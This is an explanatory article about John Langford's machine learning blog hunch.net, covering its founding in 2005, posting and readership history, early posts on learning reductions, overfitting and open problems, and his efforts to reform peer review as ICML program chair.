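# hunch.net: John Langford's blog on machine learning, 2005 to 2026

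## Why Langford started the blog, and what kind of blog it became

hunch.net is the address of *Machine Learning (Theory)*, a blog about research in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by fitting themselves to data. John Langford, a researcher in the field, began it in January 2005 and still writes it. He and a small number of guests have put up about 550 posts. They deal with mathematical results and open problems, with conferences and the way they review papers, with funding and jobs, and in later years with AI and industrial research.

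Langford received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, according to Microsoft Research. The later dates come from his CV on hunch.net. After a summer at the University of Pennsylvania and a year at IBM's Watson research center, he became a research assistant professor at TTI-Chicago, a computer science institute, in September 2003, and he held that job when he started the blog. He moved to Yahoo! Research in New York in June 2006 and to Microsoft Research in May 2012. He was a founding member of Microsoft's New York lab, according to the speaker notes for Daumé and Langford's *Vowpal Wabbit Future Plans*. He is the principal developer of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning program, and co-wrote a 2003 paper on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. He was also program chair of ICML, one of the conferences he blogged about, in 2012 and its president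 from 2020 to 2022.

### Learning theory and its conferences in 2005

The "theory" in the blog's title is learning theory, the mathematical study of when and how well an algorithm can learn to predict from data. For example, suppose a spam filter misjudges 50 out of 1,000 messages it has never seen, an error rate of 5 percent. If those messages are a random sample of all the mail still to come, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the filter's true error rate on that mail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no more than e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where e is the measured error rate and n is the number of messages. For δ = 0.05, the limit is about 8.9 percent. The guarantee fails if someone chose the filter based on its results on those same messages, which is a form of overfitting. Much of learning theory is about what can still be guaranteed in such cases. Langford's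 doctoral work was on bounds of this general kind.

*Learning Research Programs* (2005), one of the blog's early posts, is a rough guide to where different kinds of machine learning research were published. Learning theory, with "essentially no experiments", went to COLT, the Conference on Learning Theory. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, was the typical place for practical prediction algorithms and for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act to collect reward. Work on Bayesian methods, which update explicit probabilities as data come in, tended to go to NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (now NeurIPS). Langford warned that the categories overlapped and asked readers to fill in what he had missed.

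Most of the field's work appeared at these conferences rather than in journals, and the conferences were getting big. According to *Trends in Machine Learning according to Google Scholar* (2005), a 1983 workshop that brought together much of the young field had 33 papers, while NIPS in 2005 had 28 workshops alongside its main program. Researchers met for a few days a year, and most of what they said to each other in the corridors never reached anyone else.

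### The founding post

*Why I decided to run a weblog* (2005) is mostly about that lost conversation. Langford gave three reasons, and the first was a list of things a blog would make possible.

Conferences and most journals had no mechanism for public comment on papers, and Langford had often read a paper and wished he could see other people's questions and the replies. Attendees at every conference ask each other what they found interesting, but nobody collected the answers; a blog could publish shortlists. He also wanted a public debate about research directions, which he expected to lead to better decisions. Papers report new research but seldom discuss whether a line of research is worth following, and funding agencies consider that question privately, among a few people. Another use was public collaboration, open to anyone, on pieces of work too small to make a paper. Finally, he left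 room for uses that nobody had thought of yet, since people tend to miss what a new tool can do until a number of them have tried it.

His second reason was that blogs might be "revolutionary", and he backed it with a comparison of six ways in which researchers communicate.

| Medium | Speed | Reach | Permanence | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal paper | Half a year to several years | Interested people with access | Very high | Peer review |
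| Conference paper | Four to six months | Attendees, often others too | High | Peer review |
| Workshop | One to six months | Attendees | Usually low | A light check |
| Mailing list | Days | Subscribers and archive readers | Middling, given an archive | A light check |
| Conversation | Immediate | Whoever is present | Low | None |
| Blog | Immediate | Anyone interested | Middling | None |

Langford thought a blog was as good as anything he could imagine except in permanence and quality control, and that both weaknesses could be fixed. A permalink (a fixed address for a single post) already worked somewhat like a citation, although the author could change the text behind it and the address would last only as long as the website. Trackback, a feature that notified one blog when another linked to it, could show who had cited a post. He had less to offer on quality control, noting that bloggers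 reposted what they liked and that some sites were experimenting with moderation. He expected the pressures that had given academia permanent records and careful reviewing to bring both to blogs as well.

The third reason was one line: "Lance Fortnow told me so." Fortnow is a complexity theorist, and his blog, *Computational Complexity*, was already running.

Readers immediately raised the question of filtering. One commenter pointed out that peer review helps people guess how much of their reading will be worth the time, and that selectivity is probably why the better journals and conferences attract more readers. The commenter suggested that readers could perhaps do the reviewing collectively. Langford replied that he knew of no good proposal for academic filtering on a blog. He said that appointing moderators was easy, but that quality would then depend heavily on who they were. He called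 the design of an online review system an interesting research topic and said he was willing to experiment.

The objection was fair, and the table makes it look weaker than it is. Five of the six rows involve some tradeoff between speed and checking, and the post doesn't explain how a blog would avoid it. In practice, readers of hunch.net relied on knowing who Langford was, which is a cruder filter. Another commenter worried that a technical blog of this sort would probably decay after a while, and said Langford should add members to prevent it.

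### What the blog became

On the page that explains the site, Langford calls the blog "an experiment in the application of a blog to academic research". He added that whether and how it would be useful was itself a prediction problem. The page lists Drew Bagnell, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Hal Daumé and Alex Gray among the contributors. Anyone could comment or propose a guest post by email. A guest post had to be relevant, interesting and coherent to Langford, and should be no longer than a page or two.

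Most of the uses he had listed appeared within about a year. The clearest example of public comment on a paper is an early post about *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, by Yann LeCun and Fu Jie Huang. Training a probabilistic model usually requires summing over every possible answer to each example. LeCun and Huang proposed a shortcut that uses only the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Langford found the claim plausible and thought the trick might eventually help many people. He also made criticisms of a kind that reviewers usually make anonymously and in private: the paper was very hard to read, lacked a theorem, made distracting claims that he could not follow or thought untrue, and "seems lucky to have been accepted".

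People also collaborated on results smaller than a paper. Shortly before the blog's first anniversary, a post was about whether two related quantities always have a hidden common cause that is no more complicated than the information they share. Alina Beygelzimer, a frequent co-author of Langford's, supplied a counterexample. X is the result of a fair coin toss, and Y is 1 if either X or a second, hidden toss comes up 1. X and Y share about 0.31 bits of information, but no common cause that simple can account for the link between them. The post gave the example, and a comment underneath gave the rest of the proof.

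Around the end of 2005, Langford used the blog to advertise himself, a use he had not thought of when he started it. He asked readers to email him about places that would fund basic research, and said he wanted his next move to be indefinite. By June 2006 he was at Yahoo!, though nothing shows that the post led him there.

Of Langford's hopes for the blog, the least fulfilled was that other people would write for it. In *Retrospective*, a post from near the end of the second year, he explained that he had planned a general machine learning blog with many contributors but had ended up writing most of it himself. He attributed this partly to researchers being so busy that the question about a post changes from when they will write it to whether they will, and the answer is usually no. Writing clearly about things nobody yet understands was also nearly as much work on a blog as in a paper, and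 a paper counts for more. Few readers commented, so writers had little idea how a post had been received. Langford noticed that his lists of interesting conference papers drew hardly any comments but were among the most viewed things on the site.

Some posts were announcements, including the fourth, *Summer Schools* (2005). Some later ones are barely a sentence long. *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence* (2013) announces only that David McAllester, another learning theorist, had started a blog. In *Monday announcements* (2011), Langford wrote that he had resisted other people's notices because he feared the site would become a "pure announcement zone", but he agreed to collect them once a week.

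The category counts partly support him. In September 2026 the sidebar showed 116 posts under announcements and 95 under conferences, compared with 32 under reductions (methods that turn one learning problem into simpler ones), 24 under reviewing and 19 under AI. These counts cannot be added together because a post can be in several categories. The one-sentence post about McAllester, for example, is filed under AI, announcements and machine learning. The low count for AI is also weak evidence about Langford's interests, since his CV opens with the statement that he wants to solve AI and that machine learning is the way to do it, and 329 posts are filed under machine learning.

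### How many posts, and how often

In June 2026 the blog's archive held 548 posts. The oldest 323, on pages 46 to 110, were written in under four years, and the 225 on the first 45 pages were written over almost eighteen. The archive runs from newest to oldest, with five posts on every page except the last, which has three. Page 106 has posts from early 2005, and page 46, which opens with *A Healthy COLT*, has posts from the autumn of 2008.

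Langford's own figures provide a check. In *1 year* (2006) he counted 150 posts so far, and counting back through the archive from that post gives 150 as well. With one more marker, the autumn of 2011, after which only about 100 posts follow, the decline looks like this:

| Period | Posts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to January 2006 | 150 | 150 |
| January 2006 to autumn 2008 | 173 | About 65 |
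| Autumn 2008 to autumn 2011 | About 125 | About 40 |
| Autumn 2011 to June 2026 | About 100 | About 7 |

The commenter who predicted decay was right that posting would slow, though the blog continued. The decline began early, well before Langford ran a conference or worked at Microsoft. After one month without posts, he wrote that he had been "busy+uninspired" and invited disappointed readers to write something themselves.

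The old posts have mostly lasted, which is more than "semipermanent" might have suggested. But a software upgrade flattened the early threaded comments into plain lists, and Langford could not find a way around it.

### Readers

At the end of the blog's first year, Langford reported 492 comments, ten people who had posted, 72 registered users and about 2,000 visits a day. The visit count was somewhat uncertain because other sites shared the server. A year later he reported about 3,000 visitors a day. He found it odd that more people saw a post than heard a talk at the largest machine learning conference, even though a talk took far more effort.

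Some of those readers started their own blogs. Andrej Bauer, a mathematician who called Langford a good friend, wrote in *What this blog is about* (2005) that he had come across Langford's blog that April and found a community around it discussing various topics, not all of them machine learning. "Naturally I wanted to have a blog, too," he wrote. Hal Daumé started a blog on natural language processing that December. In his first post, *Welcome* (2005), he singled out Langford's among the research blogs he enjoyed reading and sometimes posting on, and said he had seen no such open forum for his own subject.

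Blogs were spreading regardless of Langford's. Only weeks after his first post, *Blogs of Note* (2005) repeated another blogger's remark that machine learning blogs were "popping up faster than you can say 'expectation-maximization'" (a standard algorithm in the field). The researcher who repeated it had started his own blog that same month to organize his thoughts, and did not mention Langford among his reasons.

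There is much better evidence that people in the field read hunch.net. GroupLens' *The Forgetting of Research Papers* (2007) discussed a post in which Langford complained that researchers cite mostly recent work and wondered whether GroupLens' line of research could help. In 2008 Corinna Cortes and four colleagues used the blog to invite "hunch.net readers" to their NIPS workshop. Braun's *Machine Learning Feeds and Twitterers* (2009) included it in a combined feed of machine learning blogs, and ACL's *Blogs*, a wiki page for computational linguists, lists it as active. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists generally, carried several of Langford's posts. Ong's *Open Machine Learning Workshop* (2014) repeated a notice from hunch.net just in case any of his readers did not also follow Langford.

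There is little testimony that the blog changed anyone's research, and most of it comes from Langford. After a year, he estimated that he had about twice as many ideas for papers as ever before, and probably twice as many as he would have had without the blog. He credited the contacts he had made through it and the discipline of publicly stating what he did not understand. He acknowledged that such counterfactuals are hard to estimate. He also said that his wrists hurt and that he was having to tell co-authors he had no time to write.

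## Learning theory, reductions and open problems: the early posts

Much of Langford's research in 2005 was on reductions, which turn one learning problem into simpler ones, usually yes-or-no questions (binary classification). He summarized the subject that February in *The State of the Reduction*. A good reduction guarantees that doing well on the simpler problems means doing well on the original one.

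Langford gave three reasons to study reductions. The first was laziness. At least ten good algorithms for yes-or-no questions already existed, and writing a reduction is much less work than inventing a new algorithm. Second, if many problems reduce to a few basic ones, researchers can tune the algorithms for those few on far more examples. Third, working out which reductions are easy, hard or impossible shows which problems are about equally difficult.

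*Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005), which Langford co-wrote for ICML, gives a deeper reason to use reductions. Nobody can prove that a program will predict well without assuming something about the data, and the usual assumptions are often false or impossible to check. A reduction doesn't need them because its guarantee is relative. If the simple predictors do well on the questions the reduction creates, the combined predictor does well on the original problem.

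### From bits to error bounds

The crudest reduction uses the fact that computers store everything as bits, so a program that can predict one bit can predict anything, one bit at a time. Langford noted that this often works badly because some of the predictions will be wrong. If each of 20 bits independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, all 20 are right only about 36 percent of the time.

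A better reduction limits the damage that such errors can do. The standard example is one-against-all, which sorts items into k classes by training k binary predictors, one to recognize each class. The program picks the class that gets a yes and guesses at random if there is a tie. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015), a later paper that Langford co-wrote, gives a bound of (k − 1)e on the error rate for the original problem, where e is the average error rate of the binary predictors. With 10 classes and an average binary error of 1 percent, the error rate is at most 9 percent.

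The factor of 9 comes from the most harmful single error, in which the predictor for the correct class wrongly outputs no. If the other nine correctly output no, only one predictor in ten has erred, but the program must guess among ten classes and is wrong nine times out of ten. A false yes does less harm because the program then guesses between two candidates and is right half the time. Making the predictors more likely to output yes therefore improves the bound to roughly (k/2)e, or about 5 percent here.

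Error-correcting codes do better. Each class is assigned a string of bits called a codeword, and each binary predictor learns to predict one bit position. For 10 classes, 16 predictors are enough to give codewords that all differ in at least 8 places. The program chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits, so at least 4 of the 16 predictors must be wrong before it picks the wrong class. The error rate is then at most 4e, or 4 percent, which matches the figure in Langford's post. The 2005 paper treats one-against-all as a weak error-correcting code, and its general theorem gives that method a slightly looser limit of 10 percent.

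The same paper includes a reduction for problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. It guarantees a cost of at most 2e times the expected sum of the costs of all the possible answers. In experiments with decision trees as the binary predictors, the version covered by the proof had an average cost of 722 on one dataset, compared with 197 for MetaCost, an existing method. A variant that trained a separate predictor for each pair of classes reduced the cost to 157.

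### Why error bounds were not enough

These guarantees are of little use when the answers to the yes-or-no questions are uncertain. Suppose the evidence leaves three possible classes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best answer to "is it this class?" is no for each of them. Three perfect binary predictors therefore produce a three-way tie, and breaking it at random gives the wrong class about 67 percent of the time. Always choosing the first class would be wrong only 60 percent of the time.

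The difference, about 0.07, is the regret, or how much worse a predictor does than the best possible predictor on the same problem. The error bound holds here because the binary predictors are wrong a third of the time on average, and (3 − 1) × 1/3 is exactly two-thirds. But the bound doesn't show that an error rate of 60 percent was possible, and collecting more data would not help, because the binary predictors are already as good as they can be.

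So Langford and his co-authors began to study how regret, rather than error, carries over from the simple problems to the original one. In his list of reduction papers, Langford describes Probing, an algorithm that estimates probabilities using only yes-or-no predictors, as the first reduction of this type. *The State of the Reduction* already included a method based on codes that turned a binary regret of r into a regret of at most 4√r, regardless of the number of classes.

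A simpler fix for one-against-all is to have each predictor estimate the probability of its class rather than output yes or no. The program then picks the class with the highest estimate. Training penalizes the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. In the example, perfect predictors now give estimates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the program picks the first class.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show in the 2015 paper that the regret is at most √(2k × r), where r is the average regret of the estimates. With three classes, the smallest error that makes the program choose a class with a true probability of 0.3 over one with 0.4 moves both estimates to 0.35. Each is then off by 0.05, which gives an average squared regret of (0.05² + 0.05²)/3, or about 0.0017. The formula then gives a limit of 0.1, which equals the regret of the wrong choice. The square root is a drawback, since halving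 the limit means cutting the regret of the estimates to a quarter. Even so, the new version beat the yes-or-no version on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Some people found it odd to measure regret against the best of all possible predictors, because they were used to comparisons within a limited set. In *Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions*, Langford proposed a more general definition that allows for such a set. He also returned to the many-classes problem as an open question, in *What is the best regret transform reduction from multiclass to binary?*

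### Whether the approach could work

A reduction can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Suppose there are three classes and a single measurement, which equals 1, 2 or 3 depending on the class. A predictor that can only split the measurement at one point cannot separate the middle class from the other two, so one-against-all fails. Comparing the classes in pairs works perfectly. None of the bounds account for this, because they all assume a given level of performance from the simple predictors.

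The 2015 paper reports that the exact numbers in the bounds had not been a good guide to which of two reductions would perform better. A method called error-correcting tournaments had much stronger theory than one-against-all, yet one-against-all often performed better in practice.

Langford had raised a broader doubt on the blog, in *Learning Reductions are Reductionist*. Breaking problems into tiny pieces had worked well elsewhere, as when computers draw realistic scenes out of triangles. But learning seems to need fairly arbitrary prior knowledge, which may not break into pieces. On the other hand, people learn all sorts of things, so perhaps a few specific algorithms with the right knowledge built in would be enough for the problems that actually come up. He called the question open.

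The post drew five replies. The best objection was that probability theory already offered what reductions promised, with rules for combining simple models into complicated ones and for hiding details that no longer matter. The answer, evidently Langford's, was that probabilistic models were indeed the most successful example of the approach so far, but were hard to compute with and sometimes predicted less well than competing methods. Only anecdotes were given for the claim about prediction.

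### Vowpal Wabbit

Langford's open-source program, Vowpal Wabbit, turned reductions into software that other people could use. The obvious script for one-against-all, which makes k copies of the data and trains k separate models, is slow, and one run can overwrite the models from another.

In Vowpal Wabbit, every learning algorithm offers the same two operations. "Predict" returns an answer and changes nothing, while "learn" returns the same answer and may update the model. Reductions offer these operations too, so a reduction can be built on either a basic algorithm or another reduction. For example, labeling the words in a sentence becomes a series of choices among options with different penalties, and each choice becomes a set of numerical predictions. The program also interleaves its models in memory so it can access them all quickly.

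The 2015 paper compared this stack with established systems for labeling sentences, in tests run by Vowpal Wabbit's own developers. In finding names in news text, Vowpal Wabbit was the most accurate for the training time and processed 220,000 to 285,000 words or symbols a second. The fastest competitor processed about 100,000 and the slowest 5,300. In labeling parts of speech, Vowpal Wabbit was roughly level with one older method and ahead of the rest; one competitor ran out of memory. The paper's stronger argument was that some problems had no good solution without reductions. In the general form of contextual bandit learning, where a program picks an action (such as which news story to show) and sees only that action's result, every known technique used a reduction.

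By 2009 the subject was established enough for Beygelzimer, Langford and Zadrozny to give a tutorial on it at ICML.

### Ways to fool yourself

In *Clever Methods of Overfitting* (2005), Langford used "overfitting" more broadly than usual, to cover anything that makes a system look better than it is. He listed eleven methods, with remedies, and said he had seen all of them used. Six of them are below.

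| Method | What happens | Langford's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter tweaking | Researchers choose settings by their results on the test data | Hold back untouched examples, use a simpler predictor or get more data |
| Choice of measure | They try several measures of success and report the most flattering | Use the measure that the problem itself calls for |
| Human-loop overfitting | Someone who has seen the test examples helps to choose the algorithm | Keep the test examples away from people |
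| Data set selection | They report only the datasets on which the method did well | Use standard datasets, or choose without looking at test data |
| Old datasets | They design algorithms around data the field has used for years | Give newer datasets more weight and prefer simple algorithms |
| Overfitting by review | Ten people submit papers and the conference accepts the best result | Be more skeptical of confident claims at selective conferences |

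Overfitting by review can happen without anyone being dishonest. If ten teams each test a method that is no better than a coin toss on 100 yes-or-no examples, the best of the ten will typically score 57 or 58 percent. Langford admitted that he had used old datasets, had altered a problem in a way that improved his results, and might have taken part in overfitting by review.

The post has 49 replies. The first commenter had twice reported results fairly and had the paper rejected both times, once for "disappointing results". Langford advised taking the long view, since researchers who cheat in these ways eventually fool themselves and can no longer trust their intuition. Aleks Jakulin suggested an index of negative results. Langford had attended a workshop on the idea in 2002 and thought it had gone badly, because negative results in machine learning are too easy to produce.

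Most of the thread is an argument between these two about cross-validation, in which researchers split their data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Many then report the average accuracy and the spread, as in 0.99 ± 0.03. Langford regarded the spread as bad statistics. The ten runs share most of their training data, so they are not independent experiments, and readers will take the spread for a margin of error that is usually too narrow. He compared it to judging a race by averaging the positions of each car's wheels.

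Jakulin replied that the spread was meant as a summary, not a margin of error. It shows how much the result depends on which examples the program trained on. He sometimes worked with doctors and wanted to give them one simple model that ambulance staff could use. If two candidate models scored 0.88 and 0.90, he wanted to know whether their results varied by 0.01 or 0.1.

Langford's best reply was an extreme case in which the labels are coin tosses and the program predicts 1 if its training data has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. If a researcher tests the program by leaving out one example at a time, every prediction is right when the full set has an even number of 1s and wrong when it has an odd number. The researcher therefore measures an accuracy of either 100 percent or 0 percent, with no spread across the tests, although the true accuracy is 50 percent.

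That settles the question for anyone who wants a guarantee, but it is a much weaker argument against Jakulin, who wanted a rough guide for choosing between ordinary programs and pointed out that a clever enough opponent can defeat any fixed method. Langford repeatedly asked him how he would use the 0.03 to make a decision, and the example of the doctors is a reasonable answer.

KDnuggets, a data science site, republished the post in January 2015 as *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them*. Its editor, Gregory Piatetsky, called it a classic and said he had made several of the mistakes himself. The machine learning blog FastML also recommends Langford's post in *two faces of overfitting*. Langford made part of the same case more formally in a 2005 journal article, *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, which argues that common ways of reporting results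 should change.

### Constants, priors and free lunches

Other early posts were about habits among theorists. Computer scientists describe how fast a program is with O() notation, which ignores constant factors, so a program that takes 5n steps and one that takes 500n are both O(n). In *The Big O and Constants in Learning*, Langford objected to using the notation in the same way for error rates. A program that runs at half the speed still gives the right answer, and a faster computer can make up the difference. But a faster computer doesn't reduce the error rate, and twice as many errors can easily stop a product from working. He thought theorists should put more effort into improving the constants, though he did not want to ban the notation.

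One of the three replies went further, citing the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. If the best program for a problem is at most B bits long, a computer could run every program up to that length in turn, a little at a time, until one produced a correct answer. This would be slower than the best program by a factor of about 2 to the power of B, an impractically large number. But the factor doesn't depend on the size of the input, so the method counts as optimal in this notation.

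In *Prior, “Prior” and Bias*, Langford distinguished two meanings of "prior". To a Bayesian, a prior is a belief about which process generates the data, held before seeing them. In the theory of prediction bounds, a "prior" is a set of weights that express how much one hopes each predictor will do well, and the theorems hold even if those hopes are misplaced. Langford used "bias" for any other way an algorithm prefers some predictors, often without anyone having stated the preference.

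A Bayesian reader replied, "You're killing me John." In the reader's view, no process generates the data; there are only the data and a person's coherent beliefs about them. Langford answered that he believed his facts were correct. The reader agreed with the mathematics but called the "facts" an interpretation of it. That seems right, because Langford had defined the Bayesian prior in terms that a Bayesian would not use.

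Langford made a stronger argument about the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, there are four ways to label two unseen emails as spam or not spam. If all four are given equal weight, any filter will label one of the two emails correctly on average. Some people concluded from the theorem that machine learning was hopeless. Langford called this "the wrong way to think about it", in a passage that a University of British Columbia blog later quoted. An algorithm only needs to do well on the problems people actually meet, and it may well do so.

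David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, has since objected to interpreting them as depending entirely on equal weights. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he points out that, loosely speaking, as many weightings favor algorithm A over algorithm B as favor B over A. So anyone defending an algorithm has to show that real problems favor it, not just that they are a special selection. This doesn't contradict Langford, who had claimed only that a good algorithm was possible.

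In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that the theorems assume learning algorithms are driven purely by data, when many standard ones also depend on a model chosen for each application. On their view, theorists can still study how well an algorithm does given its model. The resulting guarantee is relative, much like the one a reduction provides.

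Langford later gathered his doubts about the field's mathematical frameworks into *All Models of Learning have Flaws* (2007). It appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, nine years later and got 57 points.

### A map and some open problems

Langford's 2005 map of the field, *Learning Research Programs*, divided it into seven. Besides learning theory, Bayesian learning and reinforcement learning, he listed:

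- structured learning, which predicts complex outputs such as the grammar of a sentence
- unsupervised learning, which simplifies data
- applied learning, which worries about unequal costs and very large datasets
- supervised learning, which looks for practical algorithms for simpler predictions

Langford's own work crossed these divisions by using reductions to convert problems in structured, applied and reinforcement learning into ones that supervised learning algorithms could handle.

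One of Langford's aims for the blog was public debate about research directions, and posting open problems was the most direct way to start it. But after a month he had posted none, "because it's hard to give them up", so he declared an "open problems week".

One problem was whether a program good at yes-or-no questions can also do reinforcement learning. Known reductions needed a simulator of the world, and Langford wanted a reduction that needed only direct experience. He then realized that the tools for solving the problem had only just been created, and posted a rough sketch of the answer in *Solution*. He warned that probably only the few people who understood reductions well could follow it, and asked for additions while he filled in the details.

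Cross-validation was a harder problem. Langford and two colleagues had proved that splitting 1,000 examples into ten parts gives a guarantee at least as good as that from a single test on 100 examples, provided the final predictor picks one of the ten trained models at random for each prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 12 percentage points. If all ten models are identical, the result should be about as reliable as a test on all 1,000 examples, with a margin of about 4 points. The coin-toss example shows how unreliable the result can be at the other extreme. Langford asked for a way to get a tighter guarantee from the ten models, assuming only that the examples are independent, which he had tried and failed to find himself. He also took the problem to that year's COLT in a two-page paper, *The Cross Validation Problem* (2005).

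In a later post on reductions, Langford posed another problem, about speed. Choosing among k classes should take only about log₂ k steps, or 20 for a million classes, and he wanted a reduction that fast whose regret grew by no more than a constant factor. Known methods were either slower or had a factor of (log₂ k)². By 2015 he and his co-authors could cite two fast reductions that handled noisy labels, although a constant factor is a stronger requirement.

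Langford posed the most practical of these challenges in *ESPgame and image labeling*. The ESP game, created by Luis von Ahn, showed the same picture to two strangers online and asked them to agree on a label. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish had estimated that players could label most images on the web in a few months if the game became as popular as other online games. That had not happened, but the game had produced 358,000 labels for 67,000 images, and Langford organized them into a dataset that people could explore. He asked for a program that could label internet images automatically, which would help blind people and improve image search. Some labels, like "red", would be easy to predict, and others, like "funny", would be hard. He thought a good solution would probably need new learning methods.

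The post got one reply, but Langford was right about the methods. Deep neural networks transformed image recognition after 2012, and programs now routinely label and describe photographs. They learned from much larger collections than his ESP game dataset, and there is no sign that it played a part. He still linked to the dataset from his home page after he moved to Microsoft.

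## Conferences and peer review: from complaint to experiment

Langford's complaints about peer review began in the blog's first year. *Bad Reviewing* (2005) lists nine mistakes that reviewers had made, with the conferences or journals where they had made them. Reviewers had:

- refused to believe a proof, or rejected a theorem because of a trivially false counterexample
- misread the logic of a theorem, then concluded that it was old and trivial
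- insisted that a technique would not work when experiments showed that it did
- missed a flaw in the statement of a theorem
- wrongly claimed that someone had already done the work, complete with references
- reversed a paper's message and then found nothing important in it
- confused a tree with a more general kind of graph
- praised a paper they clearly did not understand
- brought in a piece of probability theory that had nothing to do with the paper

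These were only the cases in which the reviewer had written enough to show what went wrong.

Langford distinguished bad reviews from rejections. Conferences had accepted some of the papers on his list despite their bad reviews, and authors who have spent months on a paper tend to look for fault in whoever rejects it. He suggested that a bad review is one that still bothers the author years later, but this is a weak test because a fair rejection can do the same. He offered no remedy, and wrote that many smart people had tried to improve the process and that several fixes that look obvious don't work.

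The post drew 13 replies. One reader blamed conferences for giving reviewers too many papers and too little time. Another blamed authors. He had reviewed 50 to 100 papers in ten years, and he thought about a third ignored a decade of earlier work, a third were trivial or duplicated other people's, and a third barely changed something the authors had already published. A third reader wanted organizers to give reviewers feedback. Someone, evidently Langford, answered that anything adding to the organizers' load was a nonstarter. The reader then asked what the point of complaining was "if there is no will to fix the problem."

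In 2008 NIPS reviewers were still rejecting papers for reasons such as having the proof in an appendix, and Langford had come to think the cause was mostly culture. A conference that tolerates reviews written on the last day will get them every year. Reviewers at COLT expected to spend several hours on a paper, so he believed leaders could change the standard elsewhere.

### Lists of papers

Listing interesting conference papers was the easiest of the blog's founding aims to carry out, because it needed only one person who had attended and taken notes. Other researchers read the lists. In *ICML/COLT/UAI 2009 retrospective* (2009), Hal Daumé pointed his readers to Langford's list before giving 12 choices of his own, including a paper Langford had co-written. When Langford was ill for much of ICML in 2011, he recommended the one paper he had managed to catch and asked its first author, Richard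 Socher, for a list.

### Running ICML

Langford got his chance to change a conference in 2012, when he and Joelle Pineau of McGill University ran ICML's reviewing as its program chairs. In its call for papers, ICML (2011) announced that two area chairs, senior researchers who oversee reviews, would handle each paper, and that each would pick one of its reviewers. Authors could reply to the reviews and upload a revised paper. Langford wanted no single person's mistake to be enough to get a paper rejected.

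The conference usually received 550 to 600 papers. The chairs had recruited enough reviewers for about 700, but received 890. Software matched papers to reviewers by comparing the papers with the reviewers' own publications. Langford's program Vowpal Wabbit then predicted how much each reviewer would want to review papers they had not looked at. The conference accepted 243 papers, or 27 percent.

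Afterwards Langford published figures on the decisions. Reviewers scored papers from 1 (strong reject) to 4 (strong accept). No paper averaging under 2.2 got in, and every paper averaging over 3.1 did. A paper with two weak accepts and one weak reject, an average of 2.67, had a 48 percent chance of acceptance.

ICML (2012) also published the results of a survey with 575 respondents, though not everyone answered every question.

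| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Had enough time | 82% |
| Reviewers | Changed their mind about a paper after the authors' response or revision | 24% |
| Reviewers | Changed a review after discussion with other reviewers | 63% |
| Authors | Wanted the option to respond | 89% |
| Authors | Thought their response had a substantial or very strong influence | 23% |
| Authors | Wanted the option to revise | 65% |
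| Authors | Thought their revision had a substantial or very strong influence | 17% |
| Authors | Called most of their reviews high quality or "right to the point" | 72% |

Of the 124 reviewers who could compare the reviews with those at earlier ICMLs, 50 thought they were better, 67 the same and 7 worse. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the reviewers were judging their own and their colleagues' reviews. The gap between 24 and 63 percent is also hard to interpret because, as a commenter on the blog pointed out, reviewers usually waited for the authors' response before they started talking to each other.

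The revisions caused the most trouble. In the free-text comments ICML collected in 2012, one reviewer complained of suddenly having to reread several papers in a short time. An author who had run new experiments and written new sections found that the reviewers had not read them. Both complaints fit the survey, in which 47 percent of reviewers said they had not consulted a new version of any paper. Another respondent objected that, although Langford had written that controversial papers should have a chance, by his own figures ICML had rejected some papers with an average score of 3, a weak accept.

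Langford wrote two years later that only some of the changes had lasted. Written responses from authors, already routine before 2012, are still normal, but revising papers during review is not. In 2025 ICLR, a large deep learning conference, allowed it, while ICML and NeurIPS did not. Langford had also wanted ICML to accept papers directly from journals in general, but the organizers considered that too large a change. ICML did open a discussion page for every accepted paper, which was close to the public comment he had hoped for when he started the blog.

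Langford was ICML's general chair in 2016, according to its *Organizing Committee* page. He was its president-elect by 2018 and became president in 2020.

As president-elect he worked on a record of reviewers' reliability. He remembered the "panic-inducing" number of unfinished reviews on the day after the 2012 deadline. He planned to count each person's finished and unfinished reviews, and to delete the paper numbers so nobody could later work out who had reviewed which paper. Late assignments would not count against anyone, since he wanted people to accept them. This was a modest version of the feedback the reader had asked for in 2005. The record ignored the quality of reviews because he thought judgments of quality were too inconsistent to be fair.

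### Hiding the authors' names

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Readers had argued about it in the comments on the post *Bad Reviewing*. One thought an author's name should neither help nor hurt a paper. Another, who worked on algorithms, said the real mistake was expecting conferences to judge papers so finely.

*The Benefits of Double-Blind Review* is a near-transcript of a talk from a workshop on peer review at ICML 2013. The speaker first addressed the objection that reviewers can guess who wrote a paper, citing studies in which they guessed correctly only 25 to 42 percent of the time. The speaker then presented evidence of bias based on prestige, nationality, gender and race. The best-known study found that the journal *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers by women after it adopted double-blind review, although critics questioned whether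 the policy caused the increase.

The post has 17 replies. One reader listed the policy's drawbacks: authors have to remove their names, reviewers may read less closely when they don't know the author, and the policy fits badly with posting papers publicly before review. Another reader asked whether anyone had checked if the policy changed who got into machine learning conferences. Nobody in the thread knew of such a check, which is a gap because most of the evidence in the talk came from other fields.

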